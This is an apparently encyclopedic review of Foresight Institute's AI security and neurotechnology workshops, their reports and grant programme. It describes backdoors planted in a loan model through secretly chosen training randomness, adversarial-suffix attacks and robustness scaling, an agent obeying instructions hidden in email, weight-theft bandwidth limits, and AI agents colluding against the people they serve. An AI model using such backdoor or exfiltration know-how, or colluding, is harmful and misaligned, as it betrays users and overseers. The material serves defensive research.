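# Foresight Institute's workshop reports on AGI security, cryptography and multipolar scenarios

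## Foresight Institute's AI workshops, reports and grants

Foresight Institute is a San Francisco nonprofit, founded in 1986, that supports research on new technologies, including molecular machines, longevity biotechnology, brain-computer interfaces and artificial intelligence. It prefers work that is too early-stage or too interdisciplinary for established funders, and supports it with grants, prizes, fellowships and small conferences. Foresight Institute says on the crowdfunding site Manifund that its yearly workshops on AI strategy began in 2017 and turned toward computer security and cryptography in 2020. Between October 2022 and May 2024, it ran five two-day workshops on advanced AI and published a written report on each. Three were about cryptography, security and AI, and the other two were about whether neurotechnology could help make AI safe.

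Four people chaired the workshops. Allison Duettmann, the institute's president and chief executive, chaired or co-chaired all but the first. She has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy and wrote her thesis on AI safety. Mark S. Miller is chief scientist of Agoric, a company that builds smart contracts (agreements written as code that enforces them). Christine Peterson, a co-founder and former president of Foresight, coined the term "open-source software". Anders Sandberg, who trained in computational neuroscience, co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulating brains in software and co-chaired both neurotechnology workshops.

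### The ideas behind the series

Much of the programme is based on the expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, could arrive soon. The usual worry is alignment, or whether such a system would pursue what people want from it. Foresight's security workshops are also concerned with how AI systems and their owners would deal with each other. The organisers are mostly interested in multipolar scenarios, in which many AI systems, companies or states hold comparable power, as opposed to unipolar ones, in which a single actor dominates.

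Parties in a multipolar world have to cooperate without much trust, and cryptography can help them do so. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer might use one to show a regulator that a model had passed some test without revealing its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Cooperation can also be harmful, and participants call it collusion when AI agents work together against the interests of the people they serve.

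The neurotechnology workshops start instead from technologies that copy the human brain or connect to it. Whole brain emulation (WBE) means running a detailed software model of a particular brain. The hope, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), is for software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". A lo-fi emulation would be a cheaper imitation, learned from recordings of behaviour or neural activity rather than from a full map of the brain's wiring. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Speeding up any of these so that it arrives before dangerous AI would be differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

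### The five workshops

In the first report, *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, Duettmann and King cover a workshop held in October 2022. They took its themes from *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight book that Duettmann co-authored, about technologies for secure cooperation between humans and AI. The invitation, Foresight Institute's *Join Our Foresight Crypto Security AI Workshop*, describes the link as loose. Two reports followed in 2023: the one on whole brain emulation, and Foresight Institute's *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2023), on security. Two more came within a week of each other in May 2024. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) covers cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios, and Rao's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) covers brain technologies.

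| Dates and theme | Place | Chairs | Stated attendance | Sponsors | Report by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 October 2022, security | 50 Years, San Francisco | Miller | None stated (64 names listed) | Protocol Labs, Agoric | Duettmann and King |
| 22–23 May 2023, neurotechnology | Oxford | Duettmann, Sandberg | 30 invited | Thanked, not named | Foresight Institute |
| 10–11 July 2023, security | Internet Archive, San Francisco | Duettmann, Peterson, Miller | 60 invited | Internet Archive, Agoric, Filecoin Foundation | Foresight Institute |
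| 14–15 May 2024, security | Salesforce Tower, San Francisco | Duettmann | 60 | Filecoin Foundation, Protocol Labs, Agoric, Subspace Network | Foresight Institute |
| 21–22 May 2024, neurotechnology | Lighthaven, Berkeley | Duettmann, Sandberg | "Over sixty" | AE Studio, Protocol Labs | Rao |

The three security workshops focused increasingly on AI. In 2022, about a quarter of the 18 talks were mainly about AI; the rest dealt with blockchains, digital identity, private trading and, in one case, phases of matter. By May 2024, AI appeared in the title or summary of nearly every talk.

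### How a workshop becomes a report

The agenda in Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Workshop 2023* (2023) is typical of these workshops. The first day was nearly all talks, in three ninety-minute blocks of five, seven and eight speakers, so later speakers had little more than ten minutes each. At half past four, participants spent an hour forming working groups, the small teams that draft and present a project proposal. The groups worked for two hours the next morning and presented their projects after lunch. A proposal in one of these reports therefore represents about three scheduled hours of work, and it would be unfair to judge it as a research plan.

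The 2022 groups had to fill in a form that closely resembles the Heilmeier catechism, a checklist that a former head of the US defence research agency DARPA devised for judging projects. Each group had to state what it was trying to do, how people do it now, what was new, what it would cost, how long it would take, and which "mid-term and final exams" would show whether it had worked. Some groups gave quite specific answers. A team that wanted language models to stand in for people who were dead or too busy to talk put the cost of an initial prototype at about $500,000 and promised one in four months. Another proposed a long-term prediction market on the value of scientific research and put the cost at $105 million.

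Foresight dropped the form in its July 2023 report, which describes each project in a paragraph of prose and gives no budgets, timetables or team members. The May 2024 report lists names again but still omits budgets and tests of success. Of the three reports on security, only the 2022 one gives dates and criteria for checking its projects, so it is harder to find out what became of the ideas in the other two.

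Attendees voted on the projects at both 2023 workshops. In Oxford, the top three projects won development grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. At the July workshop, the winners were a tool for mapping arguments, a private AI assistant and a project on preventing collusion. The report lists no prize money for them. Participants at the Berkeley workshop voted earlier in the process, choosing among approaches after the talks and then sorting themselves into groups.

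Someone at Foresight, or a writer working for it, then summarized each talk in a paragraph and linked to a video if there was one. Foresight Institute's *Reports* dates both 2023 reports to December, five and seven months after the events. The 2024 reports came out in August and September.

### Who came and who paid

The participant lists give an employer for almost everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both had staff at all three security workshops, including Jan Leike, who in July 2023 described OpenAI's plans for aligning superintelligence, and three Anthropic employees in May 2024. Safety nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and FAR.AI each appear on at least one list, as do academics from Oxford, Cornell, Imperial College London and New York University. Investors also attended, including two people in 2022 from In-Q-Tel, which invests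 on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The neurotechnology lists have more laboratory scientists and brain-mapping start-ups, though OpenAI's Jan Kirchner attended both workshops.

Blockchain firms were the other large group. By a rough count, they employed a quarter of the 64 people on the 2022 list and about one in ten of those on the May 2024 list. They also helped pay for the workshops. Every workshop with named sponsors had at least one of Protocol Labs, Agoric, the Filecoin Foundation and Subspace Network, all of which work on blockchains or decentralised storage. Foresight used sponsors' money to subsidise junior researchers' attendance. Several sponsors also supplied speakers: Miller and Dean Tribble of Agoric, Marta Belcher of the Filecoin Foundation, and Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs.

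Foresight is open about all this. The mix of people still probably shaped what they proposed, and a different set of security engineers would probably have proposed decentralised ledgers less often. But not all the speakers promoted the sponsors' products. Kate Sills, an independent engineer, argued in 2022 that decentralised blockchains cost much more than cryptographic tools, and that a central time-stamping service is fine as long as it has competitors.

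A core group attended repeatedly. Besides Duettmann, four people are on all three security lists: Evan Miyazono, Matjaz Leonardis, Matthew McAteer and Ryan Singer. Fourteen people on the July 2023 list returned in May 2024. The overlap was greater among the brain emulation researchers. Of the 27 listed in Oxford, excluding the chairs, more than half were also at Berkeley a year later. When an idea recurs from one report to the next, the same person is often raising it again, so the repetition is weak evidence of wider agreement.

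### How far to trust the reports

The videos are the primary record and the summaries are second-hand. The reports lack summaries of two talks listed for Richard Ngo, an awkward gap in a series about multipolar AI. The May 2024 security report has an entry for Ngo, then at OpenAI, titled "What should Multi-Agent Alignment aim to Achieve", but the paragraph under it is about deepfakes and begins "In this talk, Ladish discusses". It repeats word for word the summary of a talk by Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, three pages earlier. The entry has no link to a recording, so the report contains nothing of Ngo's argument. The July 2023 agenda also lists a talk by Ngo, on steps toward a good long-term future, but the report for that workshop doesn't summarize it.

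Some numbers are also inconsistent. In May 2024, Steven Stone, a data security specialist at Zero Labs, spoke about the growth of company data. According to the summary, a typical organisation holds 240 terabytes, which will grow by 42% every 18 months and be seven times as large after five years. But at that rate the data would grow by a factor of only about 3.2 in five years (1.42 to the power 3.33), reaching roughly 770 terabytes rather than the 1,680 that a sevenfold increase implies. Even growth of 42% a year would give a factor of only 5.8. A sevenfold increase would require growth of about 79% every 18 months. The error may be Stone's or the summariser's.

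The report also omits summaries for five of the 22 presenters listed on the web page for the same event, Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), among them Jason Clinton and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. The page for the first workshop, Foresight Institute's *2022 Crypto, Security, AI Workshop*, now has the description of the 2024 workshop. Smaller inconsistencies include the institute's founding year, which is 1987 in the two 2023 reports and 1986 elsewhere.

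In the foreword to the July 2023 report, Duettmann wrote that participants disagreed about the social side of AI safety, such as funding, recruiting and public perception, and that readers should treat the views collected there as "opinion vignettes". The published report, however, has no section on those topics and goes straight from the projects to the grant programme. Her caution still applies reasonably well to the whole series, because a summary is decent evidence that a speaker raised an idea but poor evidence that the other participants accepted it.

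### The grant programme

At the July 2023 workshop, Foresight told participants about a new AI Safety Grant before its launch and encouraged them to apply, perhaps with the projects they had just drafted. The grant covered three areas that matched the workshops' themes: neurotechnology and brain emulation, cryptography and security for AI systems, and safe multipolar scenarios. In each area, Foresight also invited applications to investigate why the area might be a bad one to fund, which is unusual for a funder.

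The programme opened in August 2023 with a plan to give about $1 million a year. In its Manifund appeal, Foresight Institute reported that it had made ten grants totalling $440,000. It judged twelve further applications worth supporting but had no money for them, and it could often give successful applicants only the lower end of what they had requested. Foresight also said the programme could fail if most of the projects turned out weaker than expected, or if the three areas proved unimportant for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve little.

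In late 2024, Foresight Institute (2024) added a fourth area, automating research and forecasting, and gave the annual budget as $1.5–2 million. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) raised the figure to $4.5–5.5 million and noted that earlier grants had ranged from $10,000 to more than $300,000. These budgets are planned spending, whereas the $440,000 was actually awarded.

According to the 2025 call, peer reviewers first checked whether a proposal was in scope and eligible. Foresight then sent those that passed to at least three technical advisors and interviewed the applicants for fifteen minutes. Foresight excluded general alignment research on the grounds that other funders cover it. Grantees had to report twice a year on their spending and their progress against agreed milestones. If they complied, Foresight should have a record of what each grant produced, including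 grants that never led to a publication.

Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, differs from the earlier programme by tying funding to two shared offices, in San Francisco and Berlin. It offers desks and computing power alongside grants that are typically between $30,000 and $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in one of the offices, and considers requests for funding alone only in exceptional cases. It also wants "AI-first" projects, in which AI does most of the work. The call has three parts: computing hardware that individuals or communities own themselves, coordination and accountability, and AI-driven science in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Brain emulation is still included under science, but computer security, one of the three original areas, no longer has its own heading. Applications closed on 31 October 2026 and review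 takes about three months, so results are due in early 2027.

### Since 2024

Foresight closed its May 2024 security report by looking forward to "the 2025 edition of this workshop", which seems not to have taken place. Foresight Institute's *Workshops* lists only one event for 2025, on neurotechnology, in San Francisco that October. The next AI security workshop it lists is in Berlin on 18–19 July 2026, more than two years after the previous one.

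Foresight Institute's *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop* describes a Berlin gathering of about 80 grantees, fellows, engineers, cryptographers and funders on three subjects: AI that finds and repairs security flaws, AI that protects privacy, and decentralised AI systems that cooperate. The format, short talks followed by working groups, was much the same as before. The groups had more to gain this time, since attendees would vote a $10,000 prize to the best project, and any project begun there could seek a Foresight grant. Participants could also keep building at the Berlin office for a few weeks afterwards. Returning participants included Dmitrii Usynin, a privacy researcher at Imperial College London who had attended in July 2023 and May 2024, and Ghada Almashaqbeh, Martin Karlsson and Morgan Livingston, who had all attended the first workshop in 2022.

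Discussions in Berlin were held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from linking ideas to the people who voiced them. Foresight exempted and recorded some of the talks, including ones on zero-knowledge proofs for checking safety properties and on a framework for testing the security of groups of AI agents. The rule probably makes conversation franker, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to connect a later project with the working group that began it.

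Foresight Institute appears to have published no written report on AI security since August 2024. In February 2026, the August 2024 report was still the latest on that subject on the institute's reports page, which also had no report from the October 2025 neurotechnology workshop. In late November 2026, the institute's *All Resources* page featured videos from Berlin, and the only reports shown were two from November 2024, on space and longevity. The institute has meanwhile published a Secure AI Tech Tree, an online map of technical routes to safer AI and the obstacles along them.

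## Securing AI systems with computer security and cryptography

At the October 2022 workshop, five participants proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to check machine learning. They started from federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Duettmann and King record the group's objection that someone still runs the process centrally, and "people rightly don't trust it".

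The group first aimed to develop proofs of how well a model performs, within 6 to 12 months. In a typical scheme, the owner publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which commits the owner to one model without revealing it. The owner then runs that model on a test and attaches a proof that the score came from those weights. The group wanted to use such proofs to build markets where a customer paying for answers from a particular model could confirm that the seller had not substituted a cheaper one. The final goal, which might take several years, was decentralised training that hides the weights with either secure multi-party computation or fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stays encrypted.

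Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. This is probably the main obstacle, but the group did not estimate how much computing would be needed. One member, Chhi'mèd Künzang of Protocol Labs, gave a talk on proofs that check other proofs, which let a prover split a long computation into pieces.

The same workshop produced a much simpler security proposal, in which Mark Miller and five others suggested an annual prize for software that makes the easy way to do something also the secure way. They named it after Norm Hardy, a computer scientist who described the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing permissions it holds for another purpose. A modern example is an AI agent that reads its owner's email and obeys instructions hidden in a message. The group asked for $10,000 a year for five years, plus $5,000 for expenses.

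Foresight did set up the prize, worth $10,000 a year. Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* lists winners for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 winner is Covid Watch, a contact-tracing project, but in December 2024 Foresight Institute (2024) called that year's award, to four researchers, the "inaugural" one, so the status of the 2023 prize is unclear. The 2025 prize, which Foresight Institute (2026) announced in January 2026, went to Pardis Emami-Naeini of Duke University and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon for a security label for smart-home devices.

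The proposers would judge the prize a success if widely used systems later adopted the winners' designs. According to the prize page, the label directly influenced the US Cyber Trust Mark, a labelling scheme for connected devices. But that influence came before the award, so it was not a result of the prize.

### Backdoors, private data and identity

In July 2023, Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford described a danger that good test scores can't rule out. Suppose a bank buys a model that decides on loans. Training involves many random choices, and a dishonest supplier can replace some of them with values that look random but depend on a secret. Anyone who knows the secret can turn a refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application. The bank sees nothing wrong when it tests the model on ordinary applications. Foresight Institute credits a demonstration of this to Leonardis's "most recent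 paper" but doesn't name the paper. Leonardis left open how far the technique extends to more complex models.

A zero-knowledge proof of the model's test score wouldn't help the bank, because a model with a backdoor can still achieve that score. The bank would need evidence about how the model was trained, including where the random numbers came from. The 2022 group's long-term goal of proving that training followed agreed conditions is closer to this. The foreword to the July 2023 report mentions avoiding backdoors as a subject for the working groups, but none of the seven published projects is about avoiding them.

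Dmitrii Usynin spoke about privacy in 2023 and 2024. He warned that attackers can still extract private information from federated learning, and recommended adding differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. A randomised training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record raises the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model.

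The group that designed a private AI assistant in 2023 considered either training a model from scratch with differential privacy or fine-tuning an existing model on the user's own device. Fine-tuning seems the better fit, because a personal assistant has to learn a lot about one person, and differential privacy prevents that if it covers all of that person's records.

Another 2023 group worked on online identity. At the previous workshop, Remco Bloemen of Worldcoin had presented a system that scans people's eyes to prove that each account belongs to a different human. The 2023 group suggested that it was more useful to distinguish authorised messages from unauthorised ones, whoever or whatever wrote them. Public-key cryptography already supports this. An account holder keeps a private key, signs messages with it and gives out a matching public key, which recipients use to check the signatures.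 If the holder authorises an AI assistant to sign, the message is still valid.

Cryptographic signatures work for payments and contracts, where the recipient mainly needs to know that the right person approved something. Bloemen had voting and universal basic income in mind, where signatures don't work because one person can create thousands of keys. A signature is also only as safe as the device that makes it. The group acknowledged weaknesses in hardware keys and the threat of malware, and recommended spreading authentication over several devices.

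### Slowing the theft of model weights

In a May 2024 talk, Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, proposed protecting a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the cluster of computers that trains it. All network traffic would pass through a proxy, a gateway that enforces the limit. The weights of a large model can take up terabytes, and a thief who copies only a small part of them gets little of value. Ordinary work sends out much less data than a copy of the weights, so staff should hardly notice the limit. Foresight Institute's summary of the talk includes no figures, but the time needed to steal two terabytes, for example, would be 16 trillion bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

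| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter, 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Source code, 10 megabytes | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds |

At the lower speed, defenders have months to notice a theft that would otherwise take one night. A thief can compress the weights first, but the copy still takes more than six weeks. The limit gives almost no protection to small secrets, such as the code and training methods that would help a rival build its own model. Someone who carries a disk out avoids the network, and an insider who controls the proxy can raise the limit. The limit also doesn't stop outsiders from training an imitation on the model's answers, which the company sends out deliberately. It has to cover every place that holds a copy of the weights,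 including the servers that run the model for customers.

Anthropic has since adopted the idea. When it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced early limits on outgoing bandwidth that also rely on the large size of the weights. Warr already worked at Anthropic, so the talk may well have described the company's existing thinking, and Anthropic's adoption of the idea is weak evidence that the workshop influenced it.

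### Testing models without exposing them

A group called "Better Incentives" wanted outsiders to be able to evaluate AI models without seeing the weights. One member, Mimee Xu of New York University, had argued in a talk that evaluation was becoming unsustainable because public data was running short, private data was getting more expensive, and tests were becoming more complex and specialised. The group proposed a platform based on secure multi-party computation and run as a public-private partnership.

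In the simplest case, a developer supplies the weights and an evaluator supplies a private set of test questions. Each splits its numbers into random-looking shares and sends the shares to separate computers. Suppose the developer's secret number is 7, the evaluator's is 3, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101. The developer splits 7 into 60 and 48, which add up to 108, or 7 after wrapping around. The evaluator splits 3 into 90 and 14. One computer receives 60 and 90 and adds them to get 49. The other receives 48 and 14 and gets 62. Adding 49 and 62 gives 111, which wraps around to 10, the sum of 7 and 3. Neither computer receives either secret number.

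On the proposed platform, the parties would learn only an agreed result, such as a score. The developer wouldn't see the questions, so it couldn't train its model on them. The group also wanted to use the platform to appraise data, so that a buyer could learn how useful a dataset was before receiving it. Bonds and a tax on data would pay for the platform.

Multiplication is harder than addition because the computers need products of numbers that they hold separately, so they have to exchange disguised messages. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces, along with other operations that are even harder to do on shares. Engineers can group many of the messages together, but the method is still far slower than running the model normally. Processors that keep data encrypted in memory are a faster alternative, but the parties then have to trust the chip maker.

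The scheme has two other weaknesses. Its privacy depends on the computers' operators not pooling their shares. The developer could also submit a different model from the one it sells, unless it published a fingerprint of the weights and proved that its product matched, as in the 2022 proposal.

### Controlling the hardware

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued in May 2024 that governments would find it easier to control AI chips than AI software. Anyone can copy software, whereas the supply chain for advanced chips is small. His plan combines rules that nations can agree on with a technical layer that checks and enforces them through cryptographic software and security features in the chips. His example was the iPhone, which its owner can disable remotely after a theft. Similar features could limit what powerful chips do in sensitive locations.

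The comparison is helpful but makes the plan look stronger than it is. Phone thieves usually want to resell the phone and have little time or money to break its protection. A government that wanted to evade an agreement could take chips apart in a laboratory. Mark Davis of the chip company Crossbar told the 2023 workshop that chips are the root of trust in any secure system, and warned about the limits of off-the-shelf solutions and about new kinds of attack. Aguirre's plan also depends on replacing the advanced chips already in use, or at least accounting for them.

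Rules about location require a way to locate chips, and Deepak Maram of Cornell presented work on that problem in 2022. Internet addresses and GPS signals are easy to fake. Maram built a demonstration of an alternative that uses timestamps from web servers around the world. Timing can establish location because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a device answers a server within one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometres away, whatever location it reports. Maram was thinking of files, identities and computations in general, but the same method could work for a chip that signs its answers with a built-in key.

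### Finding software flaws first

Miller warned in 2022 that the world's software was full of security holes, that only the human effort needed to exploit them limited the damage, and that AI was removing that limit. The "Differential Cyber Defense" group of May 2024, which included Warr and Esben Kran of Apart Research, proposed to address this by recruiting security experts, fine-tuning leading AI models to find flaws in open-source software, writing patches, and reporting the flaws privately to the code's maintainers. The group also wanted a research team to publish forecasts of how AI would change cybersecurity, much as the research group Epoch AI tracks AI progress generally.

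By late 2026, frontier models could find previously unknown flaws on their own, without the special fine-tuning the group had planned. Attackers benefit as well, so the advantage depends on how quickly defenders can repair known flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they have to review each patch before accepting it. Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, another member of the group, had suggested in a talk that AI systems should supply formal proofs that their output has the properties a user asked for. Patches with such proofs would take less effort to review. Foresight Institute has moved in the same direction. Its *Secure AI Grant* covers both automated attack testing and formal verification, and AI that repairs security flaws was a main subject at the 2026 Berlin workshop.

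### What the security grants produced

Foresight's May 2024 report lists five grants for security and cryptography. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI planned to work out how much computing power an attacker needs to defeat a model, given the model's size and how much defensive training it has had. Gleave and his co-authors answer almost exactly that question in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). They tested two families of open models, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks added a short string of text to the input to make the model give the wrong answer.

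Size alone was an unreliable defence. When the models classified film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when classifying spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on successful attacks, worked much better. On several tasks it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. But models that had learned to resist text added at the end of a prompt were still vulnerable when the researchers moved that text to the beginning.

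Howe and colleagues also compared how much computing power each side needs. For a model of a given size, the computing power needed to keep an attack succeeding 2% of the time grew more slowly than the computing power used for defensive training. If it grew with the square root, for example, doubling the defender's computing power would raise the attacker's by only 41%. Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, though that extrapolates quite far from models of this size. The comparison also somewhat understates the defender's position, because defensive training happens once, whereas these attacks start afresh on every input.

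The finding about size has held up reasonably well. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) cites it and reports similar results for attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots: larger models took more resources to attack but weren't necessarily more robust in proportion.

It is harder to say how much Foresight contributed. The FAR.AI paper's acknowledgements don't mention it, and the project began in June 2023, before the grant programme opened. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which draws on US tax filings, lists a $107,110 research grant from Foresight in 2024 but doesn't name a project. That was about 1.3% of the roughly $8.2 million in grants it lists for FAR.AI that year. The paper would probably have appeared without Foresight's support.

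Kran's grant was for measuring how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, which closely matches the subject of *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), from Apart Research. The benchmark has 15 tasks in isolated test environments, chosen to cover every category in a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers ran 14 models in 80 configurations and counted a model as capable of a task if it succeeded even once, reasoning that a real attacker would also look for the configuration that worked best.

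Even a small change in set-up made a large difference. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in one format rather than another, so an evaluator who tries only one set-up can badly underestimate a model. The need to test several set-ups is also a problem for the "Better Incentives" platform, because the researchers ran each combination of model and task 37 times on average, and every run would need much more computing power under secure multi-party computation.

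According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), GPT-4o completed all 15 tasks in the benchmark, so the number of tasks solved cannot measure improvement beyond that 2024 model. The main text of the benchmark paper does not name a funder. The paper's connection to the grant is inferred from the match between the two descriptions and from Kran's role at Apart.

Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich received a grant to work on the kind of cryptographic methods that the workshops promoted. He planned to define precisely what an attacker can see and do when developers use cryptography to protect AI, for instance to watermark a model or defend it against manipulated inputs. He expected to break many existing schemes because their designers had not thought carefully enough about attackers. This was a good use of the money in principle, since a security proof that assumes too weak an attacker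 doesn't show that a system is safe from real ones.

Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security wanted to estimate how often AI security incidents happen. Standard risk assessment multiplies severity by likelihood, and Farlow argued that researchers had studied severity much more than likelihood. Likelihood is hard to measure because companies don't report every incident and nobody knows how many systems are in use. It also depends on attackers' budgets, since Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often as attackers spend more. The fifth grant went to Abhishek Singh of MIT for a hands-on AI security course for company staff, a kind of project that doesn't normally lead to a paper.

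Foresight's records don't show what came of these three grants. In November 2025, its grant page still listed Tramèr, Farlow and Apart Research, with affiliations but no results, and no longer listed Singh or FAR.AI. Tax data in Grantable's *The Foresight Institute* shows 11 grants in 2024 totalling $779,000, but FAR.AI is the only one of the five security grantees named among the ten largest recipients. The others may have received their money in a different year, from budgets for grants abroad, which the list leaves out, or through another organisation.

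## Cooperation among many AI systems, companies and states

Foresight's early strategy meetings on AGI were largely about governments and companies racing to build it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, written after the 2018 meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that competitors might cut corners on safety, and that even the suspicion that one country was close to AGI could give its rivals a reason to stop it by almost any means. They thought this race would be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race because AI is profitable, its costs were falling, and dangerous projects look much like civilian ones. They mainly advised cooperating early on concrete, low-stakes issues, so that trust and institutions would already exist when the stakes rose. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019) turned to specific projects in a second white paper with the same main title. Brian Tse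 of Oxford proposed an initiative for Chinese and foreign developers to reduce risks together, since no mechanism for that existed. Anthony Aguirre reported that another meeting that year had produced over two dozen project ideas, and that the field had enough ideas but too few people to lead projects.

### Miller's case for many balanced actors

Mark Miller thinks civilisation is already a superintelligence. Nobody could design a computer chip or feed a city alone, but people can do both through markets, firms, courts and laboratories. In a 2019 session that Miller co-led, Duettmann and colleagues described civilisation as having no goals of its own but tending to grow in certain directions. Either side can refuse a voluntary deal, so it normally has to leave both better off in their own eyes. Over many such deals, civilisation moves imperfectly toward what people want. The session's leaders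 doubted that anyone would build an AI better aligned with human interests than civilisation is. They proposed instead bringing AI systems into the existing network of people and institutions, so that nobody would have to define human values first.

In July 2023, Miller compared this with the work of James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution. Madison assumed that officials would be ambitious and sometimes dishonest, so he wanted each branch of government to be able to resist the others. Similarly, people could tolerate some untrustworthy AI systems if other systems and institutions kept them in check. According to Foresight Institute, Miller's technical counterpart to this is a security method called object capabilities. A program can use a file or a bank account only if another program has given it an unforgeable reference to it, so a program that misbehaves can damage only what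 it has access to.

Miller and his co-authors also argued that trying to concentrate AI power in one place is dangerous even if the resulting AI would be safe, because rivals couldn't be sure of that and might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

It is less clear that a balance of power would protect people. Humans staffed all of Madison's branches of government. If AI systems did most of the work and owned most of the property, they could check each other and trade voluntarily while people had little to offer any of them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, led a 2019 session on such worries. Participants asked whether human influence would decline, whether competition could eventually destroy what people value, and whether war would become permanent. They thought the most urgent question was whether ever smaller groups are becoming able to do ever more damage.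 If they are, a balance among large powers offers little protection, because a small group can cause a disaster without defeating any of those powers.

At the May 2024 workshop, Jeremiah Wagstaff of Humaic Labs proposed a global network of people and aligned AI systems that would defend against misaligned ones. According to Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI: Cryptography, Security, and Multipolar Scenarios Workshop* (2024), members would find and verify each other through a public registry of identities, ideally on a blockchain. Verifying that a system is aligned is harder than verifying its identity, and a registry would not solve that problem.

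### Delegation games

Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation presented delegation games to the July 2023 workshop as a more precise way to think about many AI systems. In a delegation game, each person hands a task to an AI agent, and the agents interact. A control problem arises when an agent doesn't do what its own person wants. A cooperation problem arises when the agents get a poor result together, even if each does what its person wants.

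*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road because of congestion. In the table, the first car's points come first.

| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beach road |
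|---|---|---|
| First car: motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other car does, so both take it and score a total of 6 points. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither car can gain by changing its choice alone. If they split up, the total would be 8. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, here 8/6, or about 1.33. A value of 1 would mean that self-interest did not lower the group's total.

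The cars have a cooperation problem even if each car's goals exactly match its passenger's. If one car's goals differ from its passenger's, for example because the passenger would prefer the scenic route, there is also a control problem. Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment and capability, and score each of the four parts from 0 to 1.

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
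| Control | How similar are the car's preferences to its passenger's? | How close does the car come to its best reply to the other car? |
| Cooperation | How similar are the cars' preferences to each other? | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome do the cars close? |

A car that picks the better road 90% of the time scores 0.9 for individual capability. The two cars score about 0.35 for collective alignment by the formula used in the paper's experiments. If both take the motorway, they score 0 for collective capability because they close none of the gap.

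The main theorem limits how far people's average welfare can fall below its best possible level. It is easiest to read when every agent's preferences differ in scale from its person's by the same factor, r:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)]

Here n is the number of people, mᵢ is the strength of person i's preferences, IAᵢ is how well that person's agent is aligned, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures differences in preferences. CC is collective capability. The agents' average welfare is w* at best, w₀ in the worst equilibrium between flawless agents, and wₑ in the worst equilibrium once their mistakes are included. If the cars are faithful and flawless and both take the motorway, every term is zero except (1 − 0) × (4 − 3), so the limit is 1 point per passenger. The passengers lose exactly that much, since they average 3 points instead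 of 4.

Sourbut and colleagues also prove that perfect control doesn't guarantee good outcomes. In some games, every agent is faithful and flawless, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as possible for everyone. Even if faithful agents cooperate perfectly, they may not maximise people's total welfare. If one agent's preferences are on a larger scale than its person's, the agents give that person too much weight when they maximise their own total welfare.

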